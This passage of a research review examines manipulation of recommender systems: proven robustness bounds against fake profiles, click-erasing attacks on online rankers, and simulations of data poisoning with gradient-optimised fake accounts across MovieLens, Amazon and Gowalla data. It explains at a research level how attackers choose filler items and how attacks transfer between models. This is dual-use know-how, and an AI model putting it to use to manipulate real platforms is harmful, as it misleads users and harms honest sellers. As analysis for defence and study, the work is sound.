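In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) imagine a new user who rates products one after another. Before each rating, the recommender gives a probability for every rating the user might choose. They compare the probabilities from a model trained on honest data with those from the same model trained on both honest and fake data, and assume that the user's ratings follow the honest model's predictions. Their main measure of distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the first n products.

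The bound applies to algorithms that they call linear. A linear algorithm learns a probability distribution over possible users. If it trains on two datasets together, the result is the average of the distributions it would learn from each, weighted by the number of profiles. One example is kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around each recorded profile and adds up the results. If a fraction r of all profiles are fake, then

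distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

The honest part of the mixture always has weight 1 − r, so whatever the fake profiles contain, the mixed model gives any sequence of n ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest model gives it. The total divergence over the sequence is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), and the average per prediction is at most 1/n of that. The bound depends on the attackers only through r, so it holds even if they coordinate and know the algorithm, every honest rating and the order in which the user will rate products.

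For yes-or-no ratings, the average loss in the chance of a correct prediction is at most the square root of half the distortion. With 10% fake profiles, this limit falls to about five percentage points after 21 ratings, so a recommender that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least about 75% of the time. Reaching the same limit takes 45 ratings with 20% fake profiles and 139 with 50%.

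Nearest-neighbour recommenders have no such protection. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which all honest users agree about every product but leave some unrated. The attacker copies each honest profile and fills the gaps with the opposite ratings. Half the profiles are now fake, and they match a real user's history as well as the honest ones do. The root-mean-square error stays at about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many products the user rates. The bound for a linear algorithm is below 0.24 after seven ratings.

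Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users, with fake profiles that promoted half the films. Distortion stayed below the theoretical limit for kernel density estimation and for naive Bayes, which behaves like a linear algorithm when there is enough data. The nearest-neighbour method was much more distorted for users with long histories. None of the three predicted ratings as accurately as Netflix's own system, but Yan and Van Roy chose only some of the settings for accuracy and did not try to maximize it. The theorem for naive Bayes is weaker because it assumes that honest and fake profiles are independent draws from two fixed distributions. An attacker who tailors each account to the ratings already on the site violates that assumption.

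Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their bound guarantees nothing about any individual product. This gap is serious because an attacker can concentrate the damage. Suppose that 10% of all profiles are fake and that thriller fans are 5% of real users. The fake profiles copy the thriller fans' tastes exactly, except that they all like the promoted item, which only 10% of real thriller fans would like. Once a user's history identifies them as a thriller fan, 69% of the matching profiles are fake, and a linear algorithm estimates about a 72% chance that the user will like the item, up from 10% without the attack. The average over all users and products still satisfies the bound. The attacker has to know what thriller fans like but doesn't need access to gradients.

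### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, introduced in 2007 and described in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), restricts each account's influence based on its record. It tracks how much each account's ratings change the predictions for a particular user. When that user later rates the same item, the account gains credit if its change made the prediction better and loses credit if it made the prediction worse. On the next item, the system scales down the account's influence so that the damage it could do doesn't exceed its credit.

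Every account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is now the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account starts with 0.001. Suppose the system measures damage as the increase in squared error and predicts a rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new account could raise that prediction to at most about 0.2025, because a larger change would do more than 0.001 of damage if the user's actual rating were 0. An attacker can build up credit by rating honestly and use it later, but the damage each account does, minus its earlier improvements, still cannot exceed c/n.

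Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n accounts can do at most c total immediate damage across all items. The guarantee needs no minimum number or share of honest raters, and it holds for any sequence of ratings, subject to mild technical conditions on the attack.

The theorem covers only a rating's immediate effect. A rating also affects later predictions, once other ratings have arrived, and the limiter does not count those effects against the account. An attacker who knows the model could exploit this. Resnick and Sami think this threat is worse for recommenders than for prediction markets, because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms and an attacker can easily work out how a rating will affect later predictions. The theorem therefore does not show that knowing the algorithm is useless against the limiter.

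Its definition of damage, an increase in prediction error, also leaves out some attacks. A seller who lifts a decent product above equally good rivals may take sales from them without increasing that error.

The limiter also limits the influence of honest newcomers, since it can't distinguish them from fake ones. Resnick and Sami proved that it discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each genuine rater. In a second paper (2008), they proved that any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard this much in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

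The proof uses accounts that rate at random, some of which will look well informed just by luck. About one in 1,000 accounts guessing yes-or-no ratings will get ten items in a row right, and about one in a million will get 20. A robust recommender has to wait until a good record is unlikely to be luck, and the wait grows by roughly one item each time the number of accounts doubles. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, the recommender has to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

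The attackers in this proof know nothing about the recommender, so resisting manipulation already requires a large sacrifice even when the attacker has no access to the model. The result depends on the number of accounts, n, which the theorem takes as given. Whether n should be a hundred or a million depends on what accounts cost on the platform. The waiting period could cover everything a genuine user ever rates if they rate only a few items. The basic scheme makes this worse by keeping a separate record for each person or group that receives recommendations. Resnick and Sami leave the safe pooling of these records to future work.

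### Votes from random groups of users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that a certain number of the items on each user's list will stay there. The method draws a random group of s users, trains a recommender on that group's ratings alone, and counts the one item it recommends to each member as a vote. After repeating this many times, it recommends to each user the ten items with the most votes for that user. A fake account can change only the votes of groups that contain it. The method works with any underlying recommender.

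By default, each group for MovieLens 100K has 200 of the 943 users. A single fake account ends up in about 21% of the groups that vote for a given user, and at least one of ten fake accounts ends up in 90.5% of them. Suppose every clean group votes for the same item. To push this item out of the top ten, the attacker needs ten other items with at least as many votes, and so has to divide the contaminated groups' votes among ten items. This becomes possible when more than ten elevenths of the groups, or 90.9%, are contaminated, which takes eleven fake accounts, since they contaminate 92.5%.

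At these settings, the method cannot guarantee even one item against more than ten fake accounts, an attack size of about 1.1%. For MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users and groups of 500, the same calculation gives 27 accounts, or about 0.45%. These are upper limits that assume all the clean groups agree. When they disagree, the guarantee covers fewer fake accounts.

Jia and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also has all the genuine ratings and whose fake accounts can each rate every item in the catalogue. They point out that an account with 1,682 film ratings would be easy to detect, and that a cap on ratings per account might allow a stronger guarantee.

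Training a recommender on every possible group would be impossible, so the method trains 100,000 recommenders and estimates the vote shares from those. It sets the confidence level so that the chance of an incorrect guarantee for any user is at most 0.1%. The theorem does better than an earlier guarantee for classifiers, adapted to recommenders. On MovieLens 10M, the adapted version could guarantee nothing once there was one fake account.

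Without an attack, voting reduced accuracy only slightly. The table shows precision, the share of the ten recommended items that users had rated in the held-out test data. BPR is a method that learns from pairs of items.

| Data and underlying recommender | Ordinary version | Voting version |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens 100K, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens 1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
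| MovieLens 1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These results come from larger groups, of 300 and 1,000 users, where the upper limits fall to 6 and 13 fake accounts. Jia and colleagues report that group size made little difference to accuracy without an attack, so smaller groups might be about as accurate.

That is less likely on a large platform. Withstanding an attack size of 1% limits each group to about 240 users, whether the platform has ten thousand users or 100 million, because a larger group would too often contain a fake. A recommender trained on 240 of 100 million people would have very little data on most of the catalogue, and the platform would have to train over 400,000 such recommenders to average one vote per user. Calculating the guarantee also requires a clean set of ratings, which an operator that already has fake accounts may not have.

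The guarantee covers attacks that make recommendations worse in general. Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work, where they would want an upper limit on the number of genuine users who see that item. If the method guarantees nine of a user's ten items, the promoted item can still take the tenth place, so keeping it out would require a guarantee for all ten.

### The cost of misleading a ranker that learns from clicks

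The results above prove limits on what an attacker can do. For rankers that learn continuously from clicks, researchers have instead proved how little manipulation is enough for an attack to succeed. In each round, such a ranker shows a user a list of K items from a fixed catalogue of L, records which ones the user clicks, and updates its estimates. One common kind, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the average click rate of items it has rarely shown, so that it keeps testing whether their true click rates are higher.

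Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, study an attacker who sees each list and the real clicks on it, and can change the clicks before they reach the ranker. An attack succeeds if, as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the promoted item is missing from the list and the number of changed clicks per round both approach zero.

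An attacker who knows that the ranker uses UCB can calculate how far each rival's average must fall and erase only the clicks that would keep it too high. The ranker then shows the rivals less and less often, so there are fewer clicks to erase. For large numbers of rounds, the total number of erased clicks grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million increases the logarithm by only 50%.

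An attacker who does not know the algorithm can use a simpler rule. If users click a rival 30% of the time and the promoted item 10% of the time, erasing two thirds of the rival's clicks makes the two items look equally attractive. The attacker estimates these rates from the real clicks and erases slightly more, to allow for error. Zuo and colleagues prove that this misleads any ranker that would normally learn the best items quickly enough to show worse ones in only a logarithmic number of rounds. The attacker again erases at most a logarithmic number of clicks, but still has to know which patterns of clicks are possible, for example whether a user can click more than one item.

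In this setting, the proved bound on the attack's cost grows with time at the same rate whether or not the attacker knows the algorithm. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the general attack has a higher cost, because its bound contains an extra term for statistical uncertainty. However, they are comparing two upper bounds with unspecified constants, and they note that nobody had proved a lower bound on the cost, even for the simpler problem of choosing one item at a time. The theorems therefore do not prove that an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm must incur a higher cost.

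In the experiments, which ran for 100,000 rounds against a UCB ranker, the tailored attack changed 50% fewer clicks on artificial data and 40% fewer on MovieLens data than a crude attack that erased every click outside a chosen set of items. Both attacks got the promoted item onto the list about equally often.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) set the harder goal of putting the promoted item in first place. Their general attack works on any ranker that learns to show the best list in nearly every round. It changes the list on the user's screen, replacing competing items with unattractive ones the attacker has uploaded. Users rarely click these replacements, and the ranker records the lack of clicks against the items it had selected. They suggest that malware in a browser extension could change the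 list this way.

The same paper also describes an attack on two particular rankers, BatchRank and TopRank. For a limited period, the attacker reports a click on the promoted item whenever it appears and erases all other clicks. Once these rankers have enough evidence to put one item above another, they keep that order. An attacker who knows the algorithm can therefore work out when the promoted item is secure at the top and stop. With BatchRank, the period is 16L times the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, where L is the number of items. For 50 items, lists of five and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 rounds and at most about 55,000 changed clicks.

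| Attack | Knowledge of the ranker | What the attacker changes | Proved upper limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, tailored | Uses a known UCB method | Real users' clicks | Logarithmic in the number of rounds |
| Zuo and colleagues, general | Algorithm unknown | Real users' clicks | Logarithmic, with an extra term for uncertainty |
| Wang and colleagues, tailored | BatchRank or TopRank | Real users' clicks | Logarithmic, with an explicit formula for the attack period |
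| Wang and colleagues, general | Algorithm unknown | The list that users see | A vanishing share of rounds, with no specific rate |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the tailored attack was clearly more effective than the general one against both rankers. Under one model of how users click, the general attack took about 500 rounds to make TopRank treat the promoted item as the best, but about 60,000 to do the same to BatchRank. The comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the algorithm, because one attack changes clicks and the other changes lists.

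Few outsiders could carry out these attacks as described. All the click attacks depend on erasing real users' clicks. Wang and colleagues compare the changed clicks to the work of click farms, but those can only add clicks. Fake accounts can lower a rival's average click rate by viewing a list without clicking, but bringing the rate down from 30% to 10% takes two such views for every real one.

The theorems also assume that the catalogue and the appeal of each item stay fixed. On a platform that adds items every day and keeps re-estimating the appeal of old ones, the promoted item might soon lose first place if the attacker stopped early. The proofs do not include a detector either. Wang and colleagues count their click attack as stealthy if a real user could produce the same number of clicks in each round, yet during the attack period the promoted item receives a click every time it appears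 and no other item receives any.

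## Simulations that compare levels of access on the same data

Most of the evidence on how much access helps an attacker comes from simulations, because a researcher can repeat an attack on the same data and change only what the attacker knows. Researchers usually take a public dataset, choose some items to promote, and use their own recommender to compute the fake accounts. They then add these accounts to the data, train the target recommender from scratch, and count the real users who now see the promoted items. The attacker has something close to white-box access if the two recommenders are of the same kind and have the same settings; otherwise, the attack has to transfer from one to the other. In all the simulations in this section, the attacker computes the accounts without any feedback from the target.

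### Full knowledge of matrix factorisation

Li and colleagues tested their gradient attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They compared the basic version, the version that imitates real users, and "uniform" accounts, which picked films and ratings at random.

When the aim was to disturb the predictions in general, the accounts that used the gradient without imitation did the most damage. Those that combined the gradient with imitation did slightly less, and the uniform accounts did the least. Both gradient methods also moved the average predicted rating of a chosen film further than the uniform accounts did. The pattern was similar for a second form of matrix factorisation, which Li and colleagues tested on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because it needs more computation.

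Imitating real users therefore weakened the attack only slightly, and it made the fake accounts somewhat harder to detect. A t-test found a significant difference between the films rated by the plain gradient accounts and those rated by real users (p < 0.05), but no significant difference for the imitators (p around 0.7).

The uniform accounts are a weak comparison, however, because they don't deliberately give the promoted film a top rating, which even the random attack of 2004 does. The study also measures predicted ratings rather than recommendation lists, and it doesn't test a target unknown to the attacker. It shows that an attacker with full knowledge can do better than random behaviour, but not how much better than an attacker who follows a sensible recipe. Fang and colleagues came closer to measuring that difference.

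### One set of fake accounts, two algorithms

Fang and colleagues build fake accounts for a graph-based recommender one at a time. For each new account, they calculate how its links to items would alter the random walks of real users who have not rated the promoted item. They use a loss that falls as the promoted item's share of each user's walk overtakes the share of every item in that user's top ten. They follow the gradient of this loss to give every item in the catalogue a weight, then use the ten items with the largest weights as the account's filler items.

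The method then discards the weights, because they are only approximate, and draws each filler rating from the distribution of real ratings for that item, as the average attack does. Optimised and average-attack accounts therefore have the same number of filler items, rate them in the same way and give the promoted item the same top rating. They differ only in which ten filler items they contain, so the comparison isolates the effect of using the gradient to choose those items.

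The table gives HR@10 for an attack size of 1%, averaged over ten randomly chosen promoted items. The attacker computed the optimised accounts on the graph-based recommender in every case, so the matrix factorisation columns show how well these accounts transfer to an algorithm that the attacker did not know. Other researchers designed the co-visitation attack for association-rule-based recommenders.

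| Attack | MovieLens, graph-based | MovieLens, matrix factorisation | Amazon Instant Video, graph-based | Amazon Instant Video, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0022 | 0.0104 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Random | 0.0030 | 0.0125 | 0.0377 | 0.4142 |
| Average | 0.0030 | 0.0125 | 0.0397 | 0.4149 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0030 | 0.0125 | 0.0372 | 0.4142 |
| Co-visitation | 0.0030 | 0.0125 | 0.0378 | 0.4145 |
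| Optimised | 0.0069 | 0.0124 | 0.0625 | 0.4158 |

On the graph-based recommender for Amazon Instant Video, the optimised attack reaches about 317 of the 5,073 real users and the average attack about 201. If the average attack's hit ratio rises evenly between attack sizes of 1% and 3%, that attack would need about 72 accounts to match the 51 optimised ones. Using the gradient saves more accounts on MovieLens, where nine optimised accounts achieve a higher hit ratio (0.0069) than 47 accounts of any simple kind (0.0052 at most). The nine accounts still put the promoted film in front of only six or seven people.

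The headline gain of 580 times comes from a separate test with unpopular promoted items in the Amazon data, where the optimised attack raised the hit ratio from 0.0001 to 0.0576. The average attack, which requires only the items' average ratings and their spread, raised it to 0.0323, about 320 times the starting value. Using the gradient therefore multiplied the result by a further 1.8. Because the starting value is rounded to four decimal places, it could be anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, so the true gain from the optimised attack is between about 380 and 1,150 times.

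How much the gradient helps depends on the attack size and the length of the list. In the Amazon data, the optimised attack's hit ratio is 75% higher than the average attack's at an attack size of 0.5%, but only 7% higher at 5%, so the choice of filler items hardly matters there once the attacker has enough accounts. On MovieLens, the optimised attack's lead does not shrink in this way. It is largest for short lists, which matter to a seller because people look at the top of a list first. At an attack size of 3%, the optimised attack's hit ratio is about nine times the best simple attack's for lists of five, and about twice for lists of 20.

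The grey-box attacker lacked only the restart probability and assumed it was 0.3. The attack worked best when the target used 0.3 and was somewhat weaker at other values, but it still did much better than the simple attacks. Not knowing this setting weakened the attack much less than not knowing the algorithm.

The optimised attack's advantage almost disappears when the same accounts are used against matrix factorisation. It leads the average attack by 0.0009 on the Amazon data, or about five users out of 5,073, and trails by 0.0001 on MovieLens. The gaps are slightly larger with more accounts. At an attack size of 5%, the optimised attack leads on MovieLens (0.0226 against 0.0198) and trails on the Amazon data (0.5852 against 0.5895).

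In the Amazon data, the black-box attack reaches over six times as many users as the white-box one. The difference comes from the target, not from the attacker's ignorance. Fang and colleagues point out that matrix factorisation works poorly on sparse data, and that the fake accounts give the promoted item far more ratings than its competitors have. Items in the dataset average only 4.5 ratings, so 51 fake top ratings make a typical item one of the best supported in the catalogue, and the filler items matter little. By contrast, a typical MovieLens film already has about 59 ratings, so nine more do not stand out.

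The experiment also didn't test an attack computed for matrix factorisation on matrix factorisation itself, so it can't measure the value of knowing the algorithm. The results show that accounts tailored to a graph-based recommender are no better than average ones on a different algorithm, but not how much better an attacker could have done with accounts tailored to that algorithm.

### Entering the neighbourhood

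Transfer looks quite different in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The target system bases each person's recommendations on their 30 nearest neighbours, so a fake account can influence someone only by becoming one of those neighbours. The loss therefore has two parts. One falls as the fake account becomes more similar to real users than their present neighbours are, and the other falls as the promoted item overtakes the items on those users' recommendation lists. The gradient again selects the filler items, and the ratings again come from each item's real distribution.

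Each fake account rates as many filler items as the average real user, which is 106 on MovieLens. The table gives HR@20 on MovieLens for randomly chosen promoted items and an attack size of 2%, or about 19 accounts. The attacker knew the neighbourhood method but not the other two targets, matrix factorisation trained on pairs of items and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). NCF adds a neural network to the comparison of user and item vectors.

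| Attack | Neighbourhood method | Matrix factorisation on pairs | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0057 | 0.0052 | 0.0079 |
| Average | 0.0057 | 0.0176 | 0.0154 |
| Co-visitation | 0.0469 | 0.0189 | 0.0169 |
| Optimised | 0.0911 | 0.0247 | 0.0247 |

Against the neighbourhood method, the optimised attack multiplies the hit ratio by 16, while the average attack achieves nothing at all. Its randomly chosen filler items probably never make a fake account similar enough to anyone to displace a real neighbour. After transfer to matrix factorisation, the optimised attack multiplies the hit ratio by 4.7. (The paper's text attaches gains of 15 and 4.7 times to an attack size of 0.5%, but its tables show them only at 2%. At 0.5%, the hit ratio rises by a factor of 1.6 on the neighbourhood method and 2.2 after transfer.)

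The optimised attack clearly outperforms the other attacks on both unfamiliar targets, and its advantage is larger on a small Amazon video dataset. With an attack size of 2%, the optimised accounts reach an HR@20 of 0.3260 on NCF, compared with 0.1657 for co-visitation and 0.0651 for the average attack.

Chen and colleagues suggest that collaborative filtering methods learn similar correlations from the same histories. This would explain why their attack transfers, but then the attack of Fang and colleagues should have transferred too. One possible reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues use fake accounts that resemble many real users, which may work against almost any collaborative filtering method, while Fang and colleagues create paths for a random walk, which may not. On MovieLens, the accounts in Chen and colleagues' study also have about ten times as many filler items.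 Neither study varies these features separately to find out which one makes an attack transfer.

The co-visitation attack is a useful comparison because it needs the data but no gradient of the target. In this study's version, it favours filler items that real users often rate together with the promoted item. On MovieLens, this rule alone achieves about half of the optimised attack's gain over no attack when the target is the neighbourhood method, 70% when it is matrix factorisation and 54% when it is NCF.

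All the attacks were much weaker when the neighbourhood method measured similarity by the distance between two users' rating vectors (Euclidean distance) instead of by the angle between them. Chen and colleagues explain that a fake account's vector can fairly easily point in the same direction as a real user's, but it is hard to bring the two close together. An attacker who knows that the target is a neighbourhood method, but not which measure it uses, could therefore badly misjudge how well the attack will work.

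Computing the accounts was cheap. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the 19 accounts for MovieLens took just under nine minutes.

### One surrogate, many targets

Tang and colleagues tested transfer more broadly on Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places such as shops and restaurants. Removing users and venues with fewer than 15 check-ins left about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users (an attack size of 1%) and trained every target model from scratch on the combined data.

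Fang and colleagues tested transfer two years before the Gowalla study, which wrongly criticises all earlier studies of optimised attacks for using the same model as surrogate and target. But the Gowalla study does compare more targets. It trains seven recommenders, including two versions of matrix factorisation trained differently, and gives hit ratios before and after the attack for six.

For every result in the table, the attacker computes the fake users on a matrix factorisation model by backpropagating through the last 10% of the training steps. The attacker promotes five venues at once, and a hit means at least one of them appears in a user's top 50. "Popular" venues are in the top 5% by number of check-ins, and "unpopular" ones are in the bottom half.

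| Target | Popular venues, before | Popular venues, after | Unpopular venues, before | Unpopular venues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, same as surrogate | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 0.0005 | 0.0183 |
| Item-based autoencoder | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 0.0005 | 0.0139 |
| NCF | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 0.0025 | 0.0114 |
| Metric learning | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 0.0019 | 0.0174 |
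| Item neighbourhoods | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 0.0069 | 0.0194 |

For popular venues, the attack gains more users on three of the unfamiliar targets than on the model the attacker designed it for. It adds about 510 users on matrix factorisation, nearly 1,400 on item neighbourhoods and only 100 on NCF. As with the Amazon data, the choice of target can affect the result more than a mismatch between surrogate and target does. An operator can't assume its system is safer just because an attacker would have to guess the algorithm. Even if the guess is wrong, the system may be easier to manipulate than the surrogate.

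Knowing the model helped the attacker when Tang and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the surrogate. Attacks on matrix factorisation and on the item-based autoencoder were most effective when computed on the same kind of model as the target. Attacks computed on the item-based autoencoder also worked well against the variational autoencoder, which has a similar structure. But it made little difference whether the target scored items by multiplying vectors or by measuring the distance between them, as metric learning does.

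The quality of the gradient also affected transfer, though not consistently. The attack that backpropagated through the training steps of matrix factorisation transferred well to every target. An attack on the other version of matrix factorisation, which used only the direct term, did much worse in most cases. With the autoencoder as surrogate, backpropagating through the training steps did not generally improve transfer over using the direct term alone. A better solution on the surrogate is therefore not always a better attack on another recommender. Fake users who clicked the promoted venues and other venues at random sometimes worked as well, but their results varied a lot between targets.

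One of the two weaknesses Tang and colleagues name is that the attack promotes unpopular items less effectively. The studies on films, videos and music all report larger gains for unpopular items, but the difference depends on whether gains are measured relative to the starting value or in number of users. On matrix factorisation, the hit ratio rises to about 37 times its starting value for unpopular venues and 1.4 times for popular ones, but this represents about 230 extra users for unpopular venues and 510 for popular ones. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern at a smaller scale. Their factor of 580 for unpopular items represents slightly fewer extra users than their factor of 33 for randomly chosen items.

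The other weakness is that the fake users can be conspicuous. They clicked a plausible mix of popular and unpopular venues and did not cluster among the surrogate's user vectors, but they stood out among the variational autoencoder's. An attacker who checks the accounts against one model therefore cannot be sure whether they will stand out in another.

### Missing layers and missing ratings

In the studies so far, the attacker has all the data but doesn't know the algorithm. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) varied access to both in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Their target is NeuMF, a version of NCF that combines matrix factorisation with a multi-layer neural network.

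Their method avoids calculating how training responds to each fake interaction. The attacker trains a surrogate on the real data plus a new account that has rated only the promoted item. Training then continues with an extra loss term that rewards high scores for the promoted item. The result is a model of what the attacker wants the target to become. The attacker uses this model's top 30 recommendations for the fake account as that account's filler items. Each time an account uses an item, the method lowers that item's chance of selection for later accounts, so that the accounts don't all look the same.

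When the attacker knew the target model's structure, settings and data, the attack reached an HR@10 of 0.0151 on MovieLens 100K at an attack size of 5%. The best competing method, the attack by Li and colleagues on matrix factorisation, reached 0.0090. When Huang and colleagues changed the number of neural network layers in the target without the attacker's knowledge, the attack's HR@10 was almost unchanged at 0.0150, and the best competing method reached 0.0096.

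This tests only a small gap in the attacker's knowledge. The attacker knows that the target is NeuMF and has all its training data, and Huang and colleagues call the setting grey-box. The test suggests that such an attacker gains little by knowing the exact number of layers. Even so, the result for unpopular films fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141. On a music dataset with 701 users, seven optimised accounts did slightly worse than seven random ones after the change, although optimised accounts did better when their number equalled 5% of users. The study averages 30 training runs because neural recommenders trained on so little data give unstable results.

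Huang and colleagues used the MovieLens 1M dataset, which has about a million ratings by 6,040 users. One attacker saw a seemingly random 30% of the ratings, and another saw all the ratings of 30% of the users. The attack used about 300 accounts, equal to 5% of the number of users.

| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
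| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| Gradient attack on matrix factorisation | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Attack on NeuMF | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |

The random attack obtains 63% of the full-knowledge attack's gain without using any information about individual items. The attack on NeuMF obtains 91% of the full-knowledge gain with 30% of the ratings.

Partial data hurt the other methods more. The gradient attack on matrix factorisation ends up well below the random attack, so a gradient computed from the wrong model and incomplete data can be worse than none. These results call for some caution because the table averages over only five promoted films. Also, 30% of this dataset is 300,000 ratings, three times as many as in all of MovieLens 100K. An outsider who knows only what a few hundred of a platform's users have done would have much less data to work with.

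In the standard attacks, every fake account interacts with the promoted item, a step that requires no gradient. Huang and colleagues tested how much of the effect comes from this step by dropping the requirement on MovieLens 100K. The competing attacks then had almost no effect. The effect of their own attack, which could still choose the promoted item if its model ranked that item highly enough, fell from 0.0151 to 0.0064.

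### Several surrogates, and systems that share their model

An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the target uses may train several. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes LOKI, an attack on recommenders that predict a user's next choice from a sequence of earlier ones. The attacker does not know the model or when the operator retrains it, but can see every user's full history. LOKI trains several recommenders on these histories and combines their rankings by a weighted vote. The attacker uses the result to simulate the target when designing the fake accounts.

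The attacker then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. At each step in a fake account's history, the program chooses which group of similar items to visit next, because learning a separate value for each of thousands of items would take too long. Its reward is the estimated rise in the promoted items' scores on the simulator. Retraining all the simulated recommenders after every trial would be slow, so the method estimates that rise with influence functions, which use derivatives of the training loss to approximate how one more data point would change a trained model.

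LOKI is a black-box attack that relies heavily on gradients from the attacker's own models, which the attacker needs data to train. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms existing attacks on four recommenders. They compared it with attacks that follow fixed rules, since attacks that need the target's architecture and parameters would not work in this setting. The comparison therefore cannot show what an attacker would gain by knowing that architecture and those parameters.

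Some platforms reveal part of the model by design. In a federated recommender, each person's interactions stay on that person's device. A server sends out the shared part of the model, usually including the item vectors, and each device calculates an update from its own data and sends it back. Every participant therefore receives information that most platforms keep private. Spattack (2025) is an attack on this kind of system. Because the server receives numerical updates instead of clicks, a malicious participant can also send an update that no plausible history of clicks would produce. An attack's success against a federated recommender can therefore reflect both knowledge of the model and more direct control over it, so it is weak evidence of how much that knowledge alone would help an attacker on an ordinary platform.

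*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) considers a case with far less knowledge, in which music fans agree on where to place an artist's song in their own playlists. The fans are real users who know only statistics about songs. Position matters because the recommender learns which songs tend to follow others. Suppose that a rare song appears in ten playlists and the fans control five of them. By putting their artist's song directly after the rare one, they supply half of the evidence about what should follow it. The same five placements after a hit song would have little effect because thousands of other placements would outweigh them. Fans need only song counts to see this difference, much as an attacker needs only visit counts to manipulate a co-visitation recommender.

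### Gradients or data

Three of the studies use MovieLens 100K and include an attack with random filler items, so we can roughly compare how much choosing the filler items carefully adds. The table shows the random-filler attack's gain as a share of the optimised attack's gain, with both measured against no attack, at the largest attack size in each study.

| Study | Attacker knows the target's algorithm and structure | Attacker does not |
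|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 5% | 18% (graph-based) | 75% (matrix factorisation) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2% | 0% (neighbourhood method) | 64% (matrix factorisation), 45% (NCF) |
| Huang and colleagues, 5% | 42% (NeuMF) | 47% (NeuMF with a different number of layers) |

When the attacker knows the target algorithm, most of the gain comes from choosing filler items well. When the target uses a different algorithm from the one the attacker optimised for, random filler items achieve between about half and three quarters of the gain. The benefit of optimisation usually shrinks, but it does not generally vanish as it did in the 1% attack by Fang and colleagues. The loss was roughly similar in the transfer test by Xie and colleagues, where between a third and a half of the gain disappeared. On the small Amazon dataset in the neighbourhood study, however, the benefit grew, because random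 filler items did relatively worse after transfer to NCF than on the neighbourhood method.

Only part of this benefit comes from access to the target's gradients. Choosing good filler items also takes data about who interacted with what, which an attack with random filler items doesn't use. The co-visitation rule on MovieLens suggests that this data and a simple rule, without gradients, can provide about half of the benefit against the neighbourhood method, and the other half comes from optimisation.

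Even that half does not require the operator's gradients, because the "white-box" attackers in these experiments use a copy of the model that they train themselves. So keeping the deployed model's parameters secret would not have stopped any of these attacks.

The studies do not test the opposite case, an attacker who has the deployed parameters but no interaction data. Such an attacker might use the item vectors to infer which items appeal to the same people, and choose filler items accordingly. How close this would come to the full attack is an open question, and it matters to operators who are considering releasing a model or have had one stolen.

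### What small, fixed datasets leave out

The effects in these simulations often involve very few people. On MovieLens 100K, the difference between 0.0151 and the next-best attack's 0.0090 amounts to fewer than six of the 943 users. Averaging over ten promoted items and repeated training runs makes the measurement of such a difference more reliable, but it doesn't make the difference more important to a seller.

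The percentages also don't carry over directly to a large platform, because the effect depends partly on how many real interactions the promoted item already has. On a platform with millions of users, 51 fake ratings might do nothing for an established product but a lot for one added the day before, while an attack size of 1% would overwhelm the real ratings of almost any item.

Researchers also make the data denser before running simulations. Tang and colleagues removed venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, and Huang and colleagues removed artists with fewer than ten listeners from the music data. Filtering makes training more stable, but it leaves out new and obscure items, which attackers would have the most reason to promote. Since sparse data are generally easier to attack, results from filtered datasets may understate how well attacks would work on these items.

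Finally, the simulations don't include users' reactions to the promoted item, because the datasets were collected years before the attack. Each experiment trains the target once on the poisoned data and counts the users who would see the item. On a real platform, those users would then click on it or ignore it, and the next round of training would include their behaviour. If they liked the item, it could keep rising after a small attack without further fake accounts. If they ignored it, the recommender might drop it within days, and the attacker would have to keep paying for more interactions.

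## Simulations in which the attacker learns only from outputs

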